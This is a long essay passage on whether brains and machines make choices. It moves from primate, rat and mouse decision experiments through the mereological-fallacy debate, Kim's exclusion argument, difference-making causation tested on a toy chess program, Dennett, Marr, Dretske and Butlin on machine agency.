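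The brain may detect the bound in a different place from where it keeps the total. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced part of it, activity in LIP built up more gradually and reached a higher level before the monkey answered. The average firing rate just before the end of the decision rose from 20.6 to 26.4. We would expect this if cells in the colliculus detect when the total is high enough, and the cells that were not silenced need a stronger signal to do so.

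Researchers still disagree about the role of area LIP. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* describes an experiment in which monkeys had to answer under time pressure. As they saw more of the motion, their accuracy improved, but the difference in LIP activity between the chosen target and the other one became weaker. This activity may therefore partly represent where to direct attention. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in a task that separated the end of a decision from its content. The monkey first looked at a neutral blue target to report that it had decided, and only then at a red target to report the direction of motion. LIP represented the end of the decision and its content separately.

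### Changing the value of a juice

In the moving-dots task, the experimenter knows which answer is right. A monkey choosing between two juices has only its own preferences to go on, which is closer to what people usually mean by a choice. Experimenters can measure these preferences by varying the amounts of juice. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice picks each about equally often, it values a drop of grape about three times as much as a drop of apple.

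On its own, this figure only summarises what the monkey did, like the rankings economists work out from menus. But *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The activity of one group reflects the value of a particular offer. A second group reflects the value of the offer the monkey chooses, and a third reflects which juice it chooses. The first group resembles the scores in the chess program's table, and the other two resemble its result.

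Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, stimulated monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex with an electric current. A weak current raised the value of individual offers, and the monkeys' choices shifted in the direction the researchers had predicted. A strong current disrupted how the monkeys valued and compared offers, and their choices became more variable. In a later experiment, reported in the paper that describes the three groups, weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the offers' values.

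Applying the weak current in the first study was roughly like overwriting the −5 in the three-move program, and the later experiment was more like tampering with the routine that finds the highest score. If researchers can disturb the comparison in a brain without changing the values, that brain has at least some of the structure that the working definition requires. Electrodes are much cruder than a programmer's tools, though, because the current affects many neighbouring cells of different kinds at once. Researchers can use them to show that activity in the region affects the choice, but not exactly what each cell contributes.

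Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, one of the researchers, went much further in WashU Medicine's account of the work. He suggested that the same circuit underlies all choices based on preferences, probably including which career to pursue and whom to marry. But the monkeys in the experiments were choosing between drinks, while someone deciding on a career has to imagine outcomes they have never experienced.

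### Paths that a rat hasn't taken

A rat at a fork in a maze also has to look ahead, and researchers have found signs that its brain represents both paths. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one particular place. Once researchers know each cell's place, they can estimate the rat's position from which cells are active.

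In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) used the activity of cells in the hippocampus to estimate where rats were in T-shaped mazes. When a rat reached the choice point, the estimated position sometimes moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. The estimate moved ahead of the rat more often than behind it, so the cells were probably not just replaying the route the rat had taken. The estimate also moved ahead in this way when a rat was recovering from a mistake.

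*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports a more regular pattern, in which the activity alternated between two upcoming paths at about eight cycles per second. Cells also switched rapidly between opposite directions of travel, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*. The alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the fork, but it didn't seem to directly control which path they took.

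These recordings give us something like the chess program's list of moves, because the place cells seem to represent paths that the rat never takes. But nobody found scores for those paths. To show that a rat chooses in the working sense, researchers would also need to find where its brain evaluates each path and change one of the evaluations, as Ballesta and colleagues did with evaluations of juices.

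### Signals of choice across the brain

Most of these experiments began with a guess about where to look. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) instead reports recordings from almost the whole brain. Twelve laboratories, working as the International Brain Laboratory, gave 139 mice the same task and used 699 probes to record from 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units, many of them mixtures of several neurons, and clearly isolated 75,708 single neurons.

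A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes missing. For long runs of trials, it was four times as likely to be on one side as on the other. The mice were right 81.4% of the time overall. When there was no patch, they were still right 58.7% of the time, because they had learned which side was more likely.

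The researchers looked for neurons whose activity in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it. They compared trials with the same stimulus and the same likely side, to exclude neurons that responded only to these. About 4% of neurons passed this test. In a similar test just after the patch appeared, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right stimuli. The neurons related to choice were in the cortex, the thalamus, the midbrain, the cerebellum and the hindbrain. Some of the strongest signals came from parts of the hindbrain that had received little attention in studies of decisions.

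Meshulam and colleagues concluded that the data rule out a model in which only a few systems produce the behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from recordings alone, because some of the areas might only receive signals about a decision made elsewhere, as LIP may do, or prepare the paws to move. The researchers say they couldn't determine what each system contributes. But the recordings do make it harder to believe that decisions happen in a single place in the brain, like the screen room in Skinner's cartoon.

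### Do brains decide at all?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) that "the brain decides" makes no sense, because only a whole animal can decide. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. An aeroplane flies but its engines don't, even though flying is an entirely mechanical process. Similarly, a monkey decides where to look, and its brain is only one of the things that enable it to.

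Their reason is that we learn words like "decide" and "believe" by learning what behaviour justifies using them. A little girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there shows that she thinks it is under the sofa, but a part of her brain can't go and look. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, reports their view that neuroscientists who reject Descartes's immaterial soul have kept his picture of a person and replaced the soul with the brain.

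Bennett and Hacker think that a computer doesn't literally calculate, since calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules, but they don't think that people who say it does are confusing a part with a whole. They would presumably say the same about "the program chose B". On their view, then, "the program chose B" and "the brain decided" are both mistaken, but only "the brain decided" also confuses a part with a whole.

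Dennett replied that empirical research has discovered parts of the brain doing things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that this justifies stretching the words. He compared these parts to a young child who only sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that by this standard a brain is also sort of an ocean, since both are grey, have wrinkled surfaces and have currents running through them. Their joke overlooks that, unlike anything an ocean does, a process in which evidence for two answers builds up until one wins has something important in common with a person weighing two answers.

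Searle objected that the brain is a part of a person's body and not of the person, so nobody is ascribing the properties of a whole to its part. Bennett and Hacker replied that the brain is a part of the human being, whether or not it is a part of the person. Searle also feared that their rules would make some scientific questions meaningless, such as how the brain causes visual experiences. Bennett and Hacker answered that scientists could still investigate which brain processes an animal needs in order to see. They seem to be right that very little research depends on the wording. For example, Katz and colleagues could report all their results by saying that the monkey decides and that its neurons fire.

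A more basic objection is to the rules themselves. *Do Brains Think?* considers the strongest challenge to be inspired by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that questions of meaning can be sharply separated from questions of fact. If he was right, discoveries can give people good reason to change how they use a word. "Atom" once meant something that couldn't be divided, but physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and points out that neuroscientists who know about it don't accept it. Their disagreement is awkward for an argument that relies on how competent speakers use words, though it wouldn't matter much in a dispute about a fact of physics.

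Bennett and Hacker are more persuasive when they complain that ascribing mental powers to parts of the brain gives only "the semblance of an explanation". Their example concerns patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained some of the patients' odd behaviour by saying that one half didn't know what the other had seen. Bennett and Hacker accept that the cut connection and the different functions of the two halves explain part of the behaviour, but they deny that "know" adds anything to the explanation. If they are right, "know" is what Craver calls a filler term, and people have mistaken it for a finding.

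The same complaint applies to "LIP decides", but the phrase isn't nonsense, because the experiments with the silencing drug counted against it. It was a poor explanation because it didn't specify what LIP was supposed to contribute. The claim that LIP adds up the evidence and the superior colliculus detects when there is enough may also be wrong, but an experimenter can use it to choose which cells to silence and to predict whether the result will be a worse judgement or a later answer.

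## Whether knowing the mechanism makes talk of choice redundant

Suppose an engineer knows everything about the three-move program, including its code, the six scores, and what every transistor does between receiving the position and printing B. She can predict the move and explain each step towards it without saying that the program chose. Some people would say she should stop using the word "chose", while others would say that the process she has traced is what the word refers to.

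### Phlogiston or fire

In the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*, Joseph Knecht wanted to give up the concept of choice, which he compared to phlogiston and caloric. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that fuels supposedly gave off, and heat by caloric, a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot things to cold ones. Later chemists decided that neither substance existed and stopped using the words. Knecht thought people should avoid a concept that thousands of years of argument had not made clearer. He also compared "choice" to "soul", a word that everyone seems to understand although nearly everyone means something different by it.

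Constant replied that "choice" is more like "fire" and "heat". These words are much older than "phlogiston" and "caloric", but chemists kept them, presumably because they name things people can observe rather than theories about them. The history of fire also weakens Knecht's point about confusion. For some two thousand years, educated Europeans thought fire was one of four elements. They were wrong about what it was, but fire was real, and later chemists could explain it.

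Whether choice is like phlogiston depends on what a speaker means by it. If the speaker is using the word in the working sense, the engineer will find what it refers to in the machine. This is why Yudkowsky compared choosing to a calculator's adding, since tracing every current in a calculator doesn't show that it wasn't adding. If the speaker instead means that a small agent inside the machine picked the move, or that physics left both A and B open, the engineer won't find any such thing.

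Nick Tarleton asked Knecht what "heat" explains that a description of the molecules wouldn't. Tarleton kept such words because they are useful, and he found "choice" a handy name for the process of not knowing what he will do, then knowing, and then doing it. Knecht asked which part of this process was the choice. It might be everything that happens in the brain in between, only the conscious part, or only whatever causes the later action. Nobody can yet answer this for a person, but the engineer can answer it for the program, whose choice runs from listing the moves to storing the result. Another reader, Robin Z, pointed out that no sharp line separates fire from other oxidation reactions, and suggested that choice may have a blurred edge too. The machine that prints the highest of three stored numbers is somewhere near that edge, but the three-move program isn't.

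On this view, the word is a convenience, and an engineer with unlimited time could do without it. List thinks she would miss something.

### What the engineer might miss

List argues, much as Newell did, that software isn't always the highest useful level of description. For some systems we need a higher level, at which the system has goals and options. If we gave up that level for people, we would have to explain voters the way physicists explain drifting air molecules.

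He also notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. For example, they ask why a self-driving car went through a junction rather than stopping. An explanation that mentions the car's options and how it ranked them answers this directly, while a list of the currents in its circuits doesn't unless someone works out what they would have been if the car had stopped.

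List chooses between levels of explanation by asking which one contains the control variables, the factors we can change to produce systematic changes in what the system does, so he doesn't always favor the higher level. If we want a committee member to raise her hand, we give her a reason to vote yes, since nobody knows which neurons to stimulate. If changing an AI system's goals or its picture of the world is likewise the best way to change its actions, he says that the system has causal control over those actions.

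### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a well-known argument against letting goals and preferences be causes in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a clash between four principles, each plausible by itself:

1. **Mental causation.** Some events have mental causes. Someone eats a peach because she wants one.
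2. **Physical completeness.** Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. **Irreducibility.** The mental cause is distinct from the physical one. A shark and a person can both be hungry for fish, although their brains differ, so hunger can't be one particular kind of brain activity.
4. **Exclusion.** An event can't have more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish.

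The same argument can be made with the program's preference for B in place of the wish for a peach. By the second principle, the charges in the program's circuits are enough to make it print B. By the third, the preference is distinct from those charges, since a computer with different chips could have the same preference. The charges and the preference aren't independent like the match and the lightning, because the charges determine what the program prefers. So by the fourth principle the charges are the only cause, which means the preference has no effect and the first principle is false in this case.

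Dualists respond by denying the second principle, but nobody would do so for a chess program. A version of Kim's question remains even on the more tempting reply, which is to deny the third principle and say that the preference, on this occasion, is a pattern of charges. Davidson could have agreed with that reply, since he thought that one event can have both a physical and a mental description. But if a single event is both a pattern of charges and a preference for B, one can still ask which of these facts about it made the program print B.

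The argument also applies to more than preferences. A subroutine can run on many kinds of chip, so by the same reasoning no subroutine ever causes anything. Yet programmers find faults by working out which subroutine caused them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about the causes that biologists, geologists and economists study.

Kim defended a related principle, that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, used it to ask whether the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation. He thought it could, but his principle implies that at least one of the two must be incomplete or depend on the other. This is much easier to accept, since the explanation "It chose B because B's worst outcome was best" does depend on the circuits that carry out the comparison.

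### Being enough and making a difference

The philosopher Stephen Yablo found a weakness in the fourth principle. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red caused nothing. Yet the cause seems to be that the target was red, not that it was crimson, since the pigeon would also have pecked at scarlet. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce it without including irrelevant detail.

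List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned this into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two things hold:

(i) in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present;

(ii) in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

For example, a drug cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more and never at a lower one. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because patients who take 200 mg also recover. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both.

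They applied the definition to experiments in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys about to reach for one of eight targets. From the neurons' average firing rates, a computer predicted the target correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so a monkey can have the same intention with its neurons in many different states. If its neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence, it would still have intended to reach for the same target and would have done so. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact sequence fails the second.

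Kim answered that his principle was about causes that produce their effects, which he took to be a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies replied that he never explained what producing is. One suggestion is that a cause produces its effect if the effect would follow in a wide range of circumstances, but then contraceptive pills would produce a man's failure to get pregnant, which they have nothing to do with. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that Kim's premises don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

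Someone who asks why the program played B usually wants to know what would have led to another move, so they need the factors that make a difference, even if Kim could still insist that only charges push other charges.

### One score or one transistor

The three-move program has exact numbers, so we can run this test on it. The program plays B partly because Black's second reply to A scores −5. Suppose the memory holds this score in eight cells, each built around one transistor. The cells stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the score is the total of the cells that are on. For −5, every cell is on except the one for 4.

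If the engineer changes the score to +2, the program plays A. Now suppose she leaves the score alone and flips a single cell:

| Cell flipped | New score | Lowest value for A | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −6 | B |
| 2 | −7 | −7 | B |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 8 | −13 | −13 | B |
| 16 | −21 | −21 | B |
| 32 | −37 | −37 | B |
| 64 | −69 | −69 | B |
| −128 | +123 | +3 | A |

Seven of the eight flips make no difference to the move. The exact pattern of cells therefore fails the second condition, like the crimson of the target. So does a score of exactly −5, since the program would also have played B at −6 or −1. What makes the difference is that the reply scores less than the +1 that B guarantees. (At exactly +1, A and B would tie.)

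In the last row, however, a single cell did change the move. As long as the other seven cells stay the same, the cell for −128 makes as much difference as the score does. List and Menzies allow for this. They proved that causes at two levels exclude each other in some systems but not in others, so one has to look at each system. Their definition also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. For example, if a target that isn't crimson is always blue, being crimson does make a difference to the pigeon.

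What makes the difference to a move can depend on details of the hardware. Engineers sometimes protect a memory by storing every bit three times and going by the majority. In such a machine, flipping any one cell would not change the move, but changing the score still would. If instead a transistor fails in the output routine and the program prints A with all its scores intact, the transistor makes the difference, and it is wrong to explain the move by the program's preferences.

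The engineer therefore has good reason to talk about scores as well as transistors, but this doesn't quite establish List's position. He asks whether we should explain a system by its algorithm or by its goals and representations, and in this program the scores belong to both explanations. They are variables in the code that represent how good a position is, so someone who knows the algorithm already knows everything that talk of goals and representations could add.

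Nobody can work out the preferences of a system like Leela by reading its parameters. Sandmann and colleagues changed many of Leela's moves by making it give less weight to the opponent's threats, though they didn't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety. List's case is stronger for such systems, but we don't yet know whether it would still hold if we had a full account of the network.

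### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) described a case in which people have traced every step of a mechanism and still can't explain what it does.

A copper wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever someone presses *a*, the red light flashes, and whenever someone presses *b*, the green one does. Scientists tap the wire, expecting to find one kind of pulse for each button. Instead, every press sends 10,000 bits, in a different pattern each time.

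They open the boxes and find that each contains a computer running an enormous program. They can follow any string of bits through box B, step by step, to the light it turns on. But they can't tell which light a new string will turn on without running it or simulating the whole process. When they alter a few bits in a string, the amber light nearly always comes on.

Then the two programmers, Al and Bo, arrive and explain. Each has spent years filling a computer with facts about the world and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Button *a* makes box A pick something it counts as true, put it into English and send it letter by letter in a standard code. Button *b* does the same with something it counts as false. Box B translates the sentence and checks it against its own store of facts. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the string isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone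 can now turn on the red light by sending box B the code for "Whales don't fly".

The scientists knew the cause of every flash, but not what the strings that caused red flashes had in common. Once they learned this, they could answer new questions. About once in a billion presses, button *a* had turned on the green light, presumably because Al's and Bo's computers disagreed about a few facts. If Bo changed one of the facts in his computer, for instance, the scientists could now say which strings would turn on a different light.

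Dennett accepted that the regularity could be described physically, by some hopelessly complicated rule about bits that would pick out exactly the red strings. He argued only that nobody could use such a rule. He also accepted that "true" isn't quite the right word for the red strings, because some of what Al and Bo put in has since turned out to be false, and some truths are too long to send. The best he could do was to describe each red string as a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes".

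A critic can say that box B doesn't really believe anything. Dennett answered that if Al and Bo had been hiding in the boxes and doing the same job by hand, everyone would have accepted that the strings worked because of what they meant. Al's and Bo's brains also work by physical steps, so he saw no good reason to treat the two cases differently. This won't convince someone like Searle, who thinks brains have something programs lack.

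Box A picks a sentence more or less at random, like Shannon's random player, and box B tests whatever it receives without comparing alternatives, so neither box chooses in any interesting way. The example is about meaning and supports talk of choice only indirectly.

The scientists had also traced billions of operations without working out that the program was simply a store of facts with rules for using them. The engineer knows which numbers are scores and what the program does with them, but someone who had only a recording of the transistors would be in the scientists' position. After thousands of games, he might still not see that White could take a queen for nothing in every position where the program took one, because those positions have very little in common as patterns of bits.

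### Breaking the chooser into parts

Getting from a recording to a design requires finding out what the parts do. This also accounts for intelligence that an explanation had taken for granted, which Dennett called a loan of intelligence. In *Brainstorms*, he compared the process to replacing one clever little man with a committee of duller ones, then each member with a committee of still duller ones, until a switch can do each job. The process stops because the members get duller at every step, whereas Skinner's cartoon never ends because each little man is as clever as the one before.

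The three-move program breaks down like this:

1. The program picks a move.
2. One routine lists the moves, another scores the positions, and a third finds the lowest score for each move and keeps the move whose lowest score is highest.
3. To do this, the third routine repeatedly takes two numbers and keeps the smaller or the larger.
4. To find out which is larger, a circuit subtracts one from the other and reads the cell that shows whether the result is negative.

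Chess no longer appears in the third step, and the fourth contains only a subtraction and a cell that is on or off.

The American philosopher Robert Cummins gave a standard for such explanations in "Functional Analysis" (1975). They explain what a system can do by showing that its ability consists of simpler abilities organised in the right way, much as an assembly line produces cars although no worker can build one. An explanation of this kind is better if the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole system's and different in kind, and if the organisation accounts for much of what the system can do. The four steps above do well by this standard. Saying that the program has a move-choosing part, which chooses the move, explains nothing, because the part has the same ability as the whole program.

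The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The first concerns what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition suits the way prices combine: buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the items doesn't matter. The second concerns how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, and the third concerns the hardware.

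At Marr's first level, the three-move program finds the move whose worst outcome is best, which makes sense against a strong opponent. Plain minimax and alpha-beta pruning are different ways of finding that move at the second level, and the circuits belong to the third. The program and the lookup table copied from it hardly differ at the first level, so whether a machine chooses, in the working sense, depends on the second level.

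An explanation that breaks an ability into parts can also fail by moving the whole problem into one of them. *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one who makes up combinations and another who chooses among them. Valéry gave most of the credit to the chooser. But if the chooser can already recognise what is valuable, he has nearly all the talent we wanted to explain.

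Programmers can do the same with boxes labelled "evaluator" and "selector". In the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish, the selector only finds the highest of a few dozen numbers. The evaluator is the network itself, and nobody has explained how it arrives at its estimates. "It picked the move with the highest estimated chance of winning" correctly describes the last step, but almost all of the skill at chess lies in making the estimates.

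A label such as "choice" can also be harmless. In *The emergence of choice*, Linhares proposed a model of how people play chess in which many small processes run at the same time. Some detect a piece on a square, others search for an attack or for a piece that could block it, and none of them selects a move. His diagram of the model has the word "choice" at the top. The word only names the result if the small processes together determine the move; otherwise, it marks where the model leaves out part of how the move is selected.

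One test is to change the names. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) complained that Yudkowsky had only replaced suggestive words with "suggestively named algorithms". The computer scientist Drew McDermott had similarly warned in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) that a programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 instead to see whether anyone would still be impressed. Shannon's evaluation function passes this test, because under the name G0034 it would still count the pieces, multiply by the weights and add up the results.

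### Triggers and wiring

A complete description of the mechanism explains how the program gets from the position to the move it plays, but not why it has parts that work this way. The American philosopher Fred Dretske separated these two questions in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing a triggering cause, which starts a process, from a structuring cause, which set up the process.

A drinks machine gives out a can when a coin's size and weight trigger its mechanism. The coin's value as money plays no part in triggering it, and a worthless disc of the same size and weight would also work. But the coin's value explains why someone built the machine to respond to discs of that kind.

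For the chess program, the trigger is the opponent's last move. The structuring cause is the programmer, together with their reasons for writing the routines that way. The engineer's recording shows how the trigger led to B, but not why the program favours winning over losing. If the programmer had wanted an opponent that small children could beat, the same position might have triggered a different move.

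Dretske's distinction also separates the search program from the lookup table. Someone had to put B beside this position in the table, so that particular response has a structuring cause. The search program's programmer wrote only general rules and didn't have to pair this position with B.

### Whose goals are they?

Dretske used the distinction to argue that most machines have no goals of their own. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room gets colder, and it switches on the heating because an engineer who knew what the bending meant connected it to the switch. That meaning mattered only to the engineer, not to the thermostat. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), he even denied that computers add, arguing that they manipulate symbols and people use the results to add. If Dretske was right, Yudkowsky's comparison weakens Yudkowsky's own argument, because a calculator doesn't really add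 any more than a program really chooses.

Dretske thought that learning makes the difference. Suppose a blue jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. From then on, something in its brain that responds to the look of monarchs also makes it stay away from them. This connection exists because of what that look meant for the jay itself, not because anyone wired it in, so he held that the jay has its own reason for staying away.

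Shannon's program never learns, so by this standard the wish to win is the programmer's. Programs that learn are harder to classify. In "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that Dretske's conditions are too broad. A network that learns by imitating examples meets them, because training connects its inputs to its outputs for a reason, but it only gets better at responding to each input separately. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and training favours outputs that lead to good results later. Butlin concluded that systems trained by reinforcement are agents, unlike those trained by imitation.

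On this view, the network that imitates Stockfish isn't an agent, however well it plays, but the Sokoban network, which learned from rewards, is. Kenton and colleagues would disagree about the Sokoban network, since under their adaptation test such a network usually counts as an agent only together with the process that trained it.

Butlin went further in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023). He argued that systems trained by reinforcement have a minimal form of agency, and that those which also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons. Shannon's program searches ahead but has not learned anything. In "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung proposed rating each system on several scales, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons, instead of classifying it as an agent or not.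 A chess program would presumably score much higher on planning than on autonomy.

Emphasizing learning raises a problem for software, because anyone can copy a trained network to another computer. The copy has never won or lost a game, but it will play just as the original does. If only a system's own history can give it goals, then either the copy has no goals or it inherits the original's history along with its parameters. An opponent can ignore the question, because his predictions will be the same either way.

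Besides, people don't choose where their own goals come from. *The Ultimate Source* deals with the worry that if a man's parents taught him to help others, they decided that he would run into a burning orphanage. Yudkowsky answered that events have long causal histories and no single true cause. The man's upbringing, his evolved emotions and his decision all caused him to run in. Yudkowsky added that the writers of comics the man read as a child may have helped make him brave, but they didn't make the decision for him, because they never pictured this fire or weighed up what to do about it.

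A commenter, Kip Werking, thought this was too easy. He imagined that an alien created a person five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple. The person then picks it up because he wants to, and nothing stops him. Werking thought most people would find this horrifying, and that they believe in free will because they want to be safe from such a thing. Yudkowsky replied that an alien is frightening because it may have further plans for its victim, while the laws of physics have no plans.

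A chess program is in the position of Werking's victim, with a programmer in place of the alien. This may be a good reason to deny that it has free will, but it doesn't settle who compared the moves. The programmer decided that a rook is worth five points and that the program should compare worst cases. But he didn't work out that A would lose a rook in this position, and he may not play well enough to have noticed.
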